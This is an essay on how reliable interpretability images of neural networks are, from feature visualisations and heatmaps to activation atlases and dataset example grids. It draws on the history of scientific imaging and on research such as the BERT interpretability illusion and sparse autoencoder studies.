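# How far images of what neural networks represent can be trusted, given the choices of the people who make them

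## What interpretability images are and how they are made

Interpretability images are pictures that researchers make to explain artificial neural networks. They include heatmaps laid over photographs, grids of example inputs, synthesised images and diagrams of connected parts. A neural network is a long calculation whose numerical settings, called weights, come from training. Developers design the training process, but *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) points out that they almost never understand the mechanisms it produces. The images are one way researchers try to understand those mechanisms. People choose the network, the inputs, the settings, the colours and the caption. Because a computer draws the images, they can still pass for mechanical records that leave their maker no discretion.

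### Units, activations and gradients

An image classifier takes in a photograph as numbers, three for each pixel (red, green and blue), and outputs a probability for each class in a fixed list. Many of the best-known interpretability images come from one classifier, InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet, which sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. A classifier works in layers, each of which turns the numbers from the layer before into new ones. A unit is a component of the network that outputs one number, its activation, for each input. Typically a unit multiplies the activations from the layer before by its weights, adds up the products, and outputs the total, or zero if the total is negative.

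A vision network runs the same detectors at every position in the picture, so *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues, 2018) describes a layer's activations as a cube. Two axes give the position, and the third gives the channel, which is the detector being run. "Unit" can mean a single cell of this cube or a whole channel. The label mixed4a:143 refers to channel 143 in the layer mixed4a.

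The gradient is the list of rates at which one number changes when other numbers change slightly. For a unit's activation *a* and pixel values *x*₁, *x*₂, …, it contains ∂*a*/∂*x*₁, ∂*a*/∂*x*₂, …. A large positive entry means that raising that pixel value a little would raise the activation. The rate holds only for small changes, so it can be a poor guide to the effect of blacking the pixel out.

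A language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. Each layer holds a list of activations for each token, so a unit has one activation per token, just as the classifier's unit had one per position in the picture. The layers also contain attention heads, which carry information from one token's place to another's. Tokens can't be changed by small amounts as pixels can, so researchers take the gradient with respect to the numbers that represent the token inside the model. To find what a unit responds to, they usually search through text. The textbook chapter *Feature Visualization* describes units that fire at the end of a line or inside web addresses, which researchers found by studying activations in the training data.

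Many units are polysemantic, meaning that they appear to respond to several unrelated things. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a unit of InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Researchers therefore often study features instead, which are directions in a layer's activations that they treat as single variables. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Training penalises it for errors in the rewritten activations and for having many features active at once.

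### Five kinds of image of a dog unit

Unit 4b:409 of InceptionV1 seems to respond to dogs. Olah (2020) used it in a conference talk, *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, to ask how anyone could know what a unit detects.

The simplest picture of such a unit is a grid of dataset examples. The researcher runs a large collection of photographs through the network, records the unit's activation for each, and displays the photographs with the highest values. Olah's grid for 4b:409 suggested a dog head detector, but he noted that the unit could also be a snout detector that takes in a wide area, or a detector for a fur texture found only on heads.

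Software makes a feature visualisation without photographs, starting from random noise. It computes the gradient of the unit's activation with respect to the pixels, shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the activation, and repeats. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert ran 2,560 steps by default in *Feature Visualization* (2017). For unit 4b:409, the result combined snout, eyes and fur in an arrangement like a head, and Olah took this to confirm the dog-head interpretation.

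A researcher makes an attribution heatmap for one particular photograph. It is a coloured map that scores each part of the input by its supposed contribution to an output, such as a class score or the activation of a unit like 4b:409. Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues calculate this score by multiplying activation by gradient. If a unit's activation is 3, and the score for "labrador retriever" rises by 0.2 per point of activation, they give the unit a score of 0.6. They apply the rule to hidden layers as well as to the input, so they can estimate how much a "floppy ear" detector at a given position contributed to classifying a photograph of a labrador. They do not claim that the rule is correct, and they think no attribution method is clearly correct yet.

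Some images are graphs that show how units or features connect. Each node is a unit or feature, often with a small feature visualisation as its icon. Each edge stands for weights, which are positive where one unit excites the next and negative where it inhibits the next. The dog-head graph in *Zoom In* has one pathway for heads that face left and another for heads that face right. The two pathways run side by side over three layers, inhibit each other, and feed into units that respond to heads facing either way. *Zoom In* adds that information about parts of heads also reaches those later units by more direct routes.

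A two-dimensional projection maps a whole layer at once. To make what they call an activation atlas, Carter, Armstrong and colleagues ran one million photographs through InceptionV1 and recorded a layer's activations at one random position in each (*Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, 2019). This gave them a million lists of several hundred numbers. An algorithm called UMAP placed the lists on a plane so that similar ones lay close together. The researchers then drew a grid over the plane, averaged the lists in each cell, and synthesised an image for each average. In the atlas for the layer mixed4c, the top left holds animal heads. These look more like generic mammal eyes, fur and noses than separate species, so a reader looking for dogs would not find a clear place for them.

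### From the network to the printed figure

All five kinds of image go through roughly the same steps.

| Step | What the software fixes | What a person decides |
|---|---|---|
| Choose model and unit | Nothing, though the weights stay the same from here on | The network, the layer, the unit or feature |
| Choose inputs | The activation for each input | The collection, its size, which part of the activation range to show |
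| Compute | The result for given settings | The method, its target, its settings, when to stop |
| Scale and colour | The conversion of each number, once a rule exists | The range, the colour map, any threshold |
| Crop and arrange | Where in the input the activation is strongest | The size of the crop, the number and order of panels, what to leave out |
| Label and caption | Nothing | The word for the unit and the claim about it |

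The choice of network limits what readers can conclude from an image. Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues write that they chose GoogLeNet because its units seem unusually meaningful. That choice is sensible for demonstrating an interface, but it makes their images poor evidence about how meaningful units are in other networks. The choice of inputs also matters, because an atlas can show only activations that the sampled photographs produced.

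A single setting in the computing step can change how a reader interprets a unit, as happened with another dog-like unit, mixed4a:143. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert first synthesised one image for it, which showed eyes and downward-curving edges, and a reader would have taken the unit for a detector of the tops of dogs' heads. They then added a diversity term to the objective, which rewards a batch of synthesised images for differing from one another. Some of the new images for the same unit had no eyes, and one had edges that curved upward, so fur texture became the better reading. Dataset examples broadly supported this reading, including a spoon close enough in colour and texture to dog fur to activate the unit.

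Later steps also change the picture, though less dramatically. The gradients of GoogLeNet contain checkerboard noise, which Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues reduced by altering the gradient calculation and cancelling out the pattern, so that it would not dominate their displays. They also drew their grids in two ways, with cells scaled to the strength of the activation and with cells of equal size, which don't show whether a response is strong or faint. For the atlas, Carter and colleagues compare the size of the grid to the width of a histogram's bins, since a bad choice can hide important features in the averages. They also tried several clustering algorithms in place of the grid, but preferred the grid partly because the clustered images looked worse and less interpretable to them.

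A fixed layout reduces this discretion. *conv2d0 · Channel 0*, a page from an online viewer for InceptionV1, has slots for the ten photographs that activate the unit most strongly, in order of activation, each beside a crop of the region most responsible. Whoever built the viewer chose the number ten, but not specifically for this unit.

Labelling in words is the last step, and it loses the most detail. For example, the label "floppy ear" fits several detectors in GoogLeNet that appear to differ in how long and droopy the ears are and in what surrounds them.

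### How much an image counts as evidence

The evidential weight of an image is how much more probable the image is if the claim it supports is true than if the claim is false:

P(image | claim true) / P(image | claim false)

Under Bayes's rule, the odds a viewer should give the claim after seeing the image are the odds they gave it before, multiplied by this ratio. If the image was equally likely to appear whether or not the claim is true, the ratio is 1 and the odds should not change, however striking the image is.

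How much weight an image carries as evidence depends on the claim it is used to support. A unit that detects cars would be very unlikely to produce a grid full of dogs' heads, so Olah's grid for 4b:409 is strong evidence for a dog detector over a car detector. But a snout detector would produce much the same grid as a head detector, because most photographs of snouts also show the head, so the likelihood ratio between "head" and "snout" is close to 1.

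Olah relied on the feature visualisation to tell the two apart. It is some evidence, since everything in a synthesised image is there because it raised the activation or because the method's settings favoured it. But mixed4a:143 responds mostly to fur, and its first synthesised image still contained eyes. Eyes are therefore not very improbable under the fur hypothesis, and "confirms" seems too strong for a single visualisation of 4b:409. The head-like arrangement of the parts is better evidence than the eyes alone.

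Intelligibility alone is even weaker evidence. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert also made images for random directions in a layer's activations, which are arbitrary mixtures of units that there is no reason to expect training to have made meaningful. These images often looked interpretable too, though less often than those for units. Suppose, with invented figures, that 60 per cent of units and 40 per cent of random directions give a readable picture. The likelihood ratio is then 1.5, so a readable picture raises the probability that a direction is one of the network's own units from 50 to 60 per cent. According to their caption, the article's examples of random directions were hand-picked for interpretability, and such selection pushes the ratio closer to 1. The ratio can also reach 1 without selection, since Sharkey and colleagues cite work in which certain gradient-based methods produced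 heatmaps that did not depend on the model at all.

Researchers distinguish faithful images from plausible ones. An image or explanation is faithful if it matches what the network computes, and plausible if it convinces the people who look at it. For mixed4a:143, the dog's head was plausible but turned out to be misleading. The spoon was faithful, although it looked like a mistake. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that faithfulness should be treated as a matter of degree, because an all-or-nothing standard may be impossible to meet in practice. A graded standard suits images well. For example, the dog's head was partly right, because dogs' heads have fur.

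### Finding hypotheses and testing them

Researchers use these images in exploratory work, where they look through them to find a hypothesis about the network, and in confirmatory work, where they test a hypothesis they already have. For a confirmatory test, they have to decide in advance how to make the image and what result would count against the hypothesis.

Explainable Intelligent Systems' *Feature Visualization*, an essay on the 2017 article of the same name, takes this distinction from psychology and classes feature visualisation as exploratory. Without constraints, the optimisation produces high-frequency patterns that activate a unit strongly but mean nothing to a human viewer. Researchers adjust the method to suppress these patterns, and keep an adjustment if it makes the images easier to understand. The essay compares this to a psychologist varying an analysis until the result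 is statistically significant, with the researcher's judgement of intelligibility replacing the significance threshold. Images made this way therefore cannot prove that networks learn intelligible features.

The argument seems right against that general claim. It is weaker against a narrow claim about one unit, because a method that favours readable pictures need not favour dogs over cars. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert also published visualisations of every channel in GoogLeNet, so they did not choose which units to show, though they still tuned the method.

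*Zoom In* takes a more favourable view of the pictures, treating a feature visualisation and a set of dataset examples together as already quite a strong argument. The synthesised image establishes a causal link to the unit's response, and the photographs show how the unit behaves in practice and whether it also reacts to something else. For the curve detectors of InceptionV1, the paper adds five other kinds of evidence, including drawn curves at controlled angles and a set of handwritten weights that largely reproduces the units' behaviour. For a dog unit, it proposes rendering a three-dimensional model of a dog's head from different angles. This test could disprove the claim that the unit responds to dogs' heads in any pose, because such a unit should keep responding as the model turns.

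Carter and colleagues used an image to form a hypothesis and then tested it. An atlas that contrasted "frying pan" with "wok" had icons resembling noodles on the wok side, which suggested that the network uses noodles to recognise woks. If so, pasting noodles into a photograph of a frying pan should push the answer towards "wok". According to OpenAI, whose researchers made the atlases with colleagues at Google, adding noodles to a corner of the image fools the model 45 per cent of the time. Carter and colleagues tried ten such patches, each on 1,000 photographs, and changed the answer to the intended class in about two cases out of five. They compared every patch with a patch of random noise to check whether it worked merely by covering the original object. With the best corner and patch size, the success rate rose to about one in two, but they chose that corner and size after seeing the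 results.

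## What makes an image a mechanical record

The idea that a scientific picture should not depend on its maker's judgement took hold in the nineteenth century. *The Image of Objectivity*, by the historians of science Daston and Galison (1992), traces its rise through atlases, the volumes of standard images that teach anatomists, botanists and physicists what to look for. The paper and Galison's later work distinguish three ideals for such images: truth to nature, mechanical objectivity and trained judgement.

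### Three ideals for scientific images

Eighteenth-century atlas makers aimed for truth to nature, which meant showing the type behind the individual specimens. To get an accurate drawing of a skeleton for his 1747 atlas, the Leiden anatomist Bernhard Albinus checked the position of its bones against a thin man who stood naked beside it, and had his artist copy it square by square through two grids. Albinus then corrected whatever in the figure seemed to him less than perfect. He saw no contradiction in this, because he wanted to show the ideal human skeleton, which his specimen only approximated.

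By the late nineteenth century many scientists saw such corrections as a temptation to resist. Under mechanical objectivity they used photographs, tracings and self-recording instruments to keep their own theories and tastes out of their images, and this mattered more to them than resemblance. Early photographs lacked colour and were often blurred, so a good drawing could look more like the specimen, but the camera left less for the scientist to decide. Some people tried to draw as mechanically as a camera. Galison (2014) recounts in *Scientific Forms of Sight* that the physiologist Otto Funke, drawing crystals under a microscope, copied even the yellow edge that he knew came from the lens.

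In his 1927 atlas of tissue sections, Erwin Christeller removed dust and crack lines from the reproductions but left the torn fringes of tissue and the gaps where soft tissue was missing, because he thought it his duty to show the limits of his technique. Daston and Galison read the torn edges as a deliberate sign of self-restraint. But the dust and the tears were both accidents of preparation, and Christeller chose which to remove. A reader can accept that choice because he stated it. In his X-ray atlas, Rudolf Grashey occasionally drew in a contour that uneven emulsion had hidden, and he too said so each time.

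In the twentieth century some scientists concluded that unedited output could mislead more than edited output. Robert Howard and his colleagues, who mapped the sun's magnetic field, removed instrument artefacts from their maps and openly acknowledged that this took some subjectivity. Two radiologists, Gerhart Schwartz and Charles Golthamer, argued in a skull atlas of the 1960s that a plain rendering could leave a lesion invisible against its background. Galison calls this ideal trained judgement. Unlike Albinus, the radiologists wanted to show the tumour in a particular skull, not a perfect tumour, and they based their authority on training that others could also undergo.

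In *Epistemic Virtues*, Galison (2019) treats the ideals as remedies for different fears. Albinus and his contemporaries feared that one odd specimen would mislead them. Their successors feared many conflicting idealisations, and twentieth-century experts feared the artefacts of their own machines. People who make images of neural networks have reason to fear all three. Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues, for example, did much the same as Howard when they cancelled out the checkerboard noise in GoogLeNet's gradients.

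### Dependence, discretion and omission

The word "mechanical" covers three properties that an image can have separately. Let *I* = *g*(*N*, *c*), where *I* is the image, *N* is the object, *c* is everything the maker chooses and *g* is the process that turns *N* and *c* into the image.

- The image **depends on its object** if, with *c* held fixed, a different *N* would have given a different *I*.
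- The maker has **no discretion** if the procedure allows only one *c*.
- The image has **no relevant omission** if any two objects that differ in a way that matters to the claim would give different images.

Early X-rays had the first property but not the other two. Nobody draws the bone in an X-ray, but a shift of the tube or a turn of the limb could make contours vanish and new ones appear. This so worried surgeons who feared malpractice suits that one New York doctor wanted sworn witnesses to how the apparatus was placed. Some parts of the body also left no trace on the plate.

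Francis Galton made composite portraits by superimposing pictures of several criminals on one photographic plate, to obtain the criminal type without an artist's help. But he still chose the sitters, and the averaging removed what distinguished them. Activation atlases also show averages, so they risk hiding differences in a similar way.

Whether an omission is relevant depends on the claim. A black-and-white photograph leaves out color, which doesn't matter for counting ribs but matters a good deal for judging an inflamed joint.

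### Photographs and brain scans

The philosopher Kendall Walton gave a well-known account of how photographs depend on their objects in *Transparent Pictures* (1984). If an explorer in the jungle hallucinates a dinosaur, it will appear in his sketches, which depend on what he believes he sees, but not in his photographs, which depend on the scene regardless of what he believes. Walton concludes that we literally see things through photographs, much as we see them through mirrors and telescopes. On his view, a photograph can be inaccurate or shaped by its maker's choices and still let us see its object, as a distorting mirror does.

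Walton adds a further condition, which matters more for neural networks: the record must preserve the similarities between things that eyesight picks up, as photographs do. A machine that automatically printed a verbal description of whatever was in front of it would fail this condition. The description would depend on the scene without passing through anyone's beliefs, yet nobody would see the scene by reading it. Walton attributes this to the different mistakes people make when reading and when looking. A reader might confuse the word "house" with "hearse", whereas someone looking at a house might confuse it with a barn.

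In *Are Neuroimages Like Photographs of the Brain?* (2007), the philosopher Adina Roskies applied this kind of test to functional brain scans and concluded that they are not like photographs. The scanner measures a magnetic signal that varies with oxygen in the blood, which varies with the activity of nerve cells. A coloured patch usually marks a statistical difference between that signal during one task and during another. The patch depends on the comparison task, the statistical model and the threshold as well as on the brain, and under lax statistics a scan has shown apparent activity in a dead salmon. Active brain tissue also doesn't look like a coloured patch. Roskies still regards scans as valuable evidence, but she worries that viewers who take them for photographs will underestimate how much inference lies between the picture and the brain.

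Readers can make the same mistake with attribution heatmaps. The colours represent calculated scores, which depend on the method and often on a baseline, the reference input against which the method measures contributions. The colours usually overlay a real photograph, which makes the whole figure look photographic. The photograph shows only the input, but it makes the coloured layer seem trustworthy, which only a test on the network could establish.

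### What changes when the object is a network

Networks are much easier to observe than natural objects. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that researchers can measure a network exactly, repeat any experiment perfectly and intervene at any point in the calculation. The French pathologist Jean Cruveilhier, by contrast, had diseased organs drawn in the 1830s because he might never see a similar case again. Anyone with a network's weights, the code, the settings and the random starting noise can recreate a published feature visualisation and compare the result with the original.

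Researchers can also check directly whether an image depends on the model by changing the weights and running the method again. They need to do this because some heatmaps have turned out not to depend on the model. Walton's further condition, that a picture preserve visual similarities between things, is harder to meet. A unit has no visible appearance, so no picture can preserve its visual similarities to other units. Dataset examples are real photographs, but a viewer sees dogs through them, and the link to the unit is a number that the viewer has to take from the caption.

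People who make these images still have discretion, and exact repetition gives them more of it. Cruveilhier had one organ and a short time to draw it, whereas a researcher can often try another setting in minutes. Suppose that a unit has nothing to do with dogs, but one setting in twenty would still produce a picture that readers take for a dog. If the settings were independent, a researcher who tried twenty would have a chance of 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent, of getting at least one such picture. Results from real settings are correlated, so the chance would be lower. But a reader who sees only the chosen picture cannot tell how many others the researcher made.

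Images also still omit information, because a researcher can read every activation but can't print them all. For one photograph, the layer mixed4c of InceptionV1 outputs 100,352 numbers (512 channels at 14 × 14 positions). Even a complete printout might not show what a reader wants to know. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that the variables that matter in a network's computation are generally not its neurons. Researchers have to posit these variables, called features, much as physicists posited subatomic particles. A picture of a feature then shows something that someone has inferred, even if the activations behind it are exact.

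This doesn't make omission a fault in itself. Ayonrinde and Jaburi treat an explanation as a kind of compression, a short description from which someone could reproduce or predict the data. They add that compression isn't enough, since it isn't obvious that a zip file helps anyone understand its contents. So an image that leaves out most of the network may still explain something, provided what it leaves out doesn't bear on the claim.

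### The microscope comparison

*Zoom In* compares images of units to the first views through a microscope. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues recall that microscopes let biologists study a new kind of object, the cell, as well as making zoology more precise. The paper suggests that images of neural networks may have brought research on them to a similar, if more modest, turning point. It also accepts that early observers can be wrong, citing three claims Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839. Biologists still accept two of them, but the third, that cells form much as crystals do, was badly wrong. The paper offers its own three claims about networks with the same allowance for error.

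The obvious objection is that a cell has a shape before anyone looks at it, whereas software has to synthesise a picture for a unit. A defender can reply that microscopy is less direct than it looks. Microscopists slice and stain their specimens, and lenses like Funke's add colours. Researchers came to trust microscope images because other instruments and experiments agreed with them, and they can test images of networks in the same way. They can also alter a network exactly as they like and look again, which Schwann could not do with a cell.

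This seems a good reply, but the history of microscopy also shows how far a theory can shape a picture of a real specimen. Camillo Golgi believed the brain was one connected net. In his 1906 Nobel lecture he showed drawings that he said he had prepared from nature, though he also called them "semi-schematic". According to Galison, Santiago Ramón y Cajal, who shared the prize and thought the brain consisted of nearly separate cells, was so angry that he could hardly sit still. Ten years earlier, M. Allen Starr had published photographs of nerve cells and cited Golgi's own staining method as proof that each cell was an independent entity. Later work supported Cajal's view. Golgi made his error despite using a microscope, because his theory influenced how he drew what he saw.

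### Legibility that the analyst adds

Offert and Bell (2020), in *Towards Open Computer Vision Methods*, attribute the opacity of neural networks to the difference between human and machine perception as much as to the size of the models, and they base their argument about feature visualisation on this difference. Unconstrained optimisation produces meaningless patterns, so analysts add constraints called regularisers, or restrict the search to images that a second network, trained on photographs, can generate. These constraints bring in human expectations about what pictures look like. The more legible the image becomes, the less it shows of the network's own way of representing things, so it is better to treat it as an illustration than as a trace.

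The objection, in the notation above, is that *I* is legible because of *c*, not *N*. One reply is that other sciences need added assumptions too. Galison describes how the Event Horizon Telescope team makes images of black holes from data too sparse to yield a picture without prior assumptions. If those assumptions are too strong, the team will see only what it put in. Its imaging groups therefore work in secret from one another before comparing results, and they vary their assumptions to see what changes. Researchers could likewise vary their regularisers and trust only what appears under several reasonable choices. Galison adds that it remains a question whether a team has varied its assumptions enough, and the same question arises for regularisers.

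Another reply is that the unconstrained image may be no closer to the truth. It shows which of all possible arrays of pixels activates the unit most. Someone who wants to know what the unit does with photographs is asking about a far smaller set of inputs, so a constraint that keeps the search near that set is part of the question. This reply works only if the network processes the constrained images much as it processes photographs, which can't be established by how natural they look to a person.

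Offert and Bell don't reject the technique. They used it on a network trained on a small collection of art, where it suggested that the network recognised portraits largely by drapery, although they had expected faces to matter most. They also visualised the "fence" output of an InceptionV3 classifier and saw what looked like people confined behind a fence. They found such people in only 1 to 5 per cent of the 1,300 training photographs in that class.

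The inspection confirms that the training data contain these scenes. Offert and Bell infer that people behind a fence make a photograph more fence-like to the classifier. That is plausible, but neither the visualisation nor the inspection tests it. A direct test would add people to photographs of fences, or remove them, and measure the change in the classifier's fence score. Offert and Bell also selected by hand the visualisations that showed unexpected properties of the data, so the fence example is little evidence of how often such visualisations lead to a discovery.

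### Explanations made after the fact

All these images are post-hoc explanations, which people make with a separate method after training. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin and others argue that high-stakes decisions call for models simple enough to understand directly. A complete post-hoc explanation of a complex network would be as hard to follow as the network itself, and a simpler one must be wrong somewhere.

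Oh (2024), in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*, accepts the dilemma but denies that it is fatal. Scientists often learn from simplified models because they know roughly where the simplifications fail. Oh asks the same of post-hoc explanations and calls the standard "bounded factivity", or truth within stated limits. Users have to say where an explanation holds, draw predictions from it and test them. The defence covers only supervised models used in scientific research, not generative models such as chatbots. It also excludes methods that perform no better than random attribution, and Oh accepts evidence that many popular methods are among them.

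Oh also compares networks with human experts. Studies suggest that experts' attention often doesn't match the reasons they give, which look more like reconstructions after the event. We trust experts anyway because of their record. This comparison gives Oh's argument less support than it needs, because a doctor's record of correct diagnoses is a reason to trust her next diagnosis but little evidence that her account of how she reached it is true. Trusting a heatmap on similar grounds would require a record of heatmaps being right about networks. Oh does note that researchers can inspect a network's internal states far more systematically than an expert's mind.

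A related difficulty is that some tests check an explanation against the world instead of against the model. Oh distinguishes the natural phenomenon *f*, the trained model *h* that approximates it, and the explanation *p* that approximates the model. In one of Oh's examples, a model diagnoses a disease, an attribution method suggests a biological mechanism, and researchers check the mechanism against medical evidence. If the mechanism is real, they have learned something about *f*. But the model might have reached its diagnoses in some other way, in which case *p* is right about the disease and wrong about *h*. That may be acceptable for Oh's purpose, scientific discovery, but finding out what the network represents requires a test on the network.

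Ayonrinde and Jaburi set a stricter standard for that purpose. An explanation is faithful to the extent that the intermediate activations it implies match the network's own, layer by layer, over a stated range of inputs. Predicting the same outputs as the network is not enough. A single heatmap or synthesised image can't meet this standard alone because it implies no such sequence of activations. A graph of features could be tested if its makers specified how to calculate each node from the ones before it.

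## Choosing which inputs and units to show

A grid of dataset examples seems to involve less interpretation than a heatmap or a synthesised image, because it contains only real photographs or sentences, chosen by a fixed rule. The rule selects the inputs with the highest activations, often the top ten or twenty. Anyone who follows it with the same network, unit, dataset and number of examples gets the same grid.

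To rank photographs for a channel of an image classifier, a researcher has to turn the activations at all positions in each photograph into a single number. Nanfack, Fulleringer and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks on the Interpretation of Neuron Activation Maximization*, combine the squares of the activations. Taking the largest value instead would favour photographs with one strong response over those with many moderate ones. For text, the researcher decides how much to show around each token. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) includes five tokens on either side, while *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) includes up to 32 preceding tokens. If the researcher shows too little, a unit that responds to the topic of a paragraph can seem to detect single words.

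Three larger choices matter more: the dataset, the part of the activation range to show, and the units that reach the paper.

### One neuron in three datasets

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) tested what happens when only the dataset changes. They ran BERT, a 2018 language model, on 624,712 sentences from four collections: questions from the website Quora, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a random part of Wikipedia, and online novels. For each sentence, they took the 768 numbers that BERT's last layer produces for a marker at the start. Researchers often use these numbers as a summary of the whole sentence. The paper calls each of the 768 positions a neuron.

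On the Quora questions, the sentences that activated neuron 221 most strongly asked what songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and others meant. On the question-answering passages, the top sentences began with dates and reported events such as a plan for a football stadium. In the top sentences from the novels, characters pulled out a document, a business card and a walkie-talkie. Someone who saw only one of these lists could have labelled the neuron confidently, but the labels from different lists would have been unrelated.

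To find out how common this was, two annotators noted any property that several sentences in each set of ten shared, such as a topic, a phrase or a similar length. They knew which dataset the sentences came from, but not whether the sentences were top-ranked or randomly drawn.

| How the ten sentences were chosen | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Annotators disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest activation of a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% |
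| Furthest along a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| At random | 29 | 14% | 38% |

Across the four datasets, the researchers counted an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron.

The patterns were at least partly real, since annotators found them almost six times as often in top-ranked sentences as in random ones. But they found patterns about as often for random directions as for neurons (a likelihood ratio of about 1). *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, stresses this comparison and notes that the study gives no confidence intervals. With only 25 sets, a standard 95 per cent interval for the neurons runs from about 61 to 91 per cent, so the data can't rule out a moderate difference between neurons and random directions, either way.

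The result may also depend on which numbers the study called neurons. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes units that apply their own threshold, as InceptionV1's do, from positions in the running total that a language model passes between layers. There is reason to expect training to align meanings with individual units of the first kind, but little reason to expect this for the second. BERT's summary numbers are closer to the second kind, so it isn't very surprising that they did no better than random directions while InceptionV1's units did somewhat better.

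### Why the lists disagreed

Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion to the datasets, to the way BERT arranges sentences, and to the annotators.

The four datasets occupy separate regions of BERT's 768-dimensional space, and a simple linear classifier could tell with high accuracy which dataset a sentence came from. The top ten sentences in a dataset are therefore the ones furthest along the neuron's direction within that dataset's region. Similarly, someone trying to work out what latitude means from a list of Italy's northernmost towns, which are mostly German-speaking, might conclude that it measures how much German people speak. A list of Japan's northernmost towns, which include fishing ports, could suggest a different meaning.

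BERT also places similar sentences near one another, so the most extreme sentences in almost any direction are likely to be neighbours and to share a topic. The researchers checked this by comparing the distances among the top sentences with the distances from each top sentence to its nearest neighbours. The two sets of distances overlapped more for lists with a pattern than for lists without one, with mean scores of 0.026 and 0.010 on a scale from 0 to 1. The difference is statistically clear, but both scores are low, so closeness probably isn't the whole explanation. A few unusual sentences also appeared repeatedly. One question about a Dr. Dre lyric was among the strongest for 56 neurons, and the most distant 1 per cent of Quora questions filled 48 per cent of all top-ten places. But the illusion persisted when the researchers removed these outliers.

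The annotators contributed too. One found 0.56 patterns per direction and another found 1.6.

Some neurons did keep a stable relation to certain words across all four datasets, though a list of ten sentences is a poor way to find them. The researchers sorted the sentences into five bands by activation and checked whether the frequency of a given word rose or fell steadily from band to band. Within a single dataset it did so for 23 to 30 per cent of pairs of a neuron and a word, against 1.7 per cent by chance. It did so in all four datasets for only 1.9 per cent of pairs, but chance would produce that result far less often.

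Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend repeating such experiments on several datasets. Dataset size also matters. Gurnee and colleagues studied a neuron in a small language model. In a sample of 300 million tokens, it responded to many unrelated phrases, including "prime factors" and "International Coven". In a sample of 10 billion tokens, 16 of its top 20 examples came from German words beginning "Schönhe". A researcher who saw only those 20 examples would probably have called the neuron a detector for a fragment of German.

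A dataset can also be too narrow to reveal what a unit does. When Gurnee and colleagues searched for neurons using people's names, they found some that seemed to respond to particular kinds of athlete. Judging by average activations for every word in the vocabulary, most of these neurons seemed to respond to anything connected with a sport, while the supposed hockey neuron seemed to be about Canada.

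### Sampling across the activation range

The ten questions that most strongly activate a unit are 0.006 per cent of a dataset of 164,246 Quora questions, and the unit may respond quite differently to the rest. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) reports that different concepts activate the same neuron to different degrees, and that the activations for each concept follow a roughly bell-shaped distribution. A top-ten grid might then show only the concept with the highest range of activations.

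In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) at the AI company Anthropic wanted to correct this weakness in their own earlier work. They had trained a sparse autoencoder on a small language model. They divided the range from zero to a unit's maximum activation into 11 bands of equal width and sampled examples from every band. One of the researchers then scored 412 bands from 162 features and neurons on a scale up to 14, without knowing which were features and which were neurons. The median score was 12 for feature bands and 0 for neuron bands, meaning he couldn't form even a hypothesis about a typical neuron. Higher bands fitted the proposed interpretations better than lower ones.

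For a few features they also measured **specificity**, the proportion of a feature's active tokens that come from the context it supposedly detects. One feature seemed to respond to Arabic script, which a program can recognise from the characters. Arabic script made up 0.13 per cent of the training tokens but 81 per cent of the tokens that activated the feature. It made up 98 per cent of the tokens with an activation above 5, and 25 per cent of those that barely activated the feature. A grid of the top ten examples would have shown almost only Arabic and would not have revealed the other text that weakly activated the feature.

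Bricken and colleagues argue that strong activations deserve the most attention because they change the model's predictions more, and most of the feature's total activation comes from Arabic text. This argument is sound for their one-layer model, where a feature's effect on the output is nearly proportional to its activation, but they concede that it is less secure for larger models. Even among the weakest activations, Arabic is about 190 times as common as in the training data, so the label is incomplete there but still informative.

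Specificity also doesn't measure how often a feature fails to activate in its context. In random samples of Arabic text, the feature repeatedly failed to activate on the prefix that means "the", where a different feature was active instead. Measuring specificity requires a context that a program can define, and the definition may be wrong. For a feature that seemed to detect DNA sequences, most disagreements between the feature and the program arose because the program rejected real sequences that contained spaces or punctuation.

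Sampling in bands can still miss rare responses. Gurnee and colleagues point out that a neuron that seems to respond only to French might also respond to something so uncommon that no random sample contains it. They suggest looking at the neuron's strongest examples in collections unlikely to contain much French. Top examples are useful here because one strong response to something unrelated would count heavily against the label.

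### How recent work samples examples

Since 2023 many researchers have given the examples to a language model, which writes a description of the feature, so the choice of examples now affects the description as well as the image. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, compared ways of choosing them. Descriptions based only on the top examples were concise and accurate for those examples but often failed to cover the rest. Descriptions based on a random sample of the active examples covered more of them but sometimes fit the strongest ones less well. Sampling from each tenth of the distribution of activations could make a description too broad to mean much.

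The last result shows why "across the range" needs a definition. Weak activations are usually far more common than strong ones. Sampling from bands of equal width, as *Towards Monosemanticity* does, therefore gives strong activations a larger share of the sample than they have in the data. Sampling from tenths that each hold the same number of examples fills most of the sample with weak activations.

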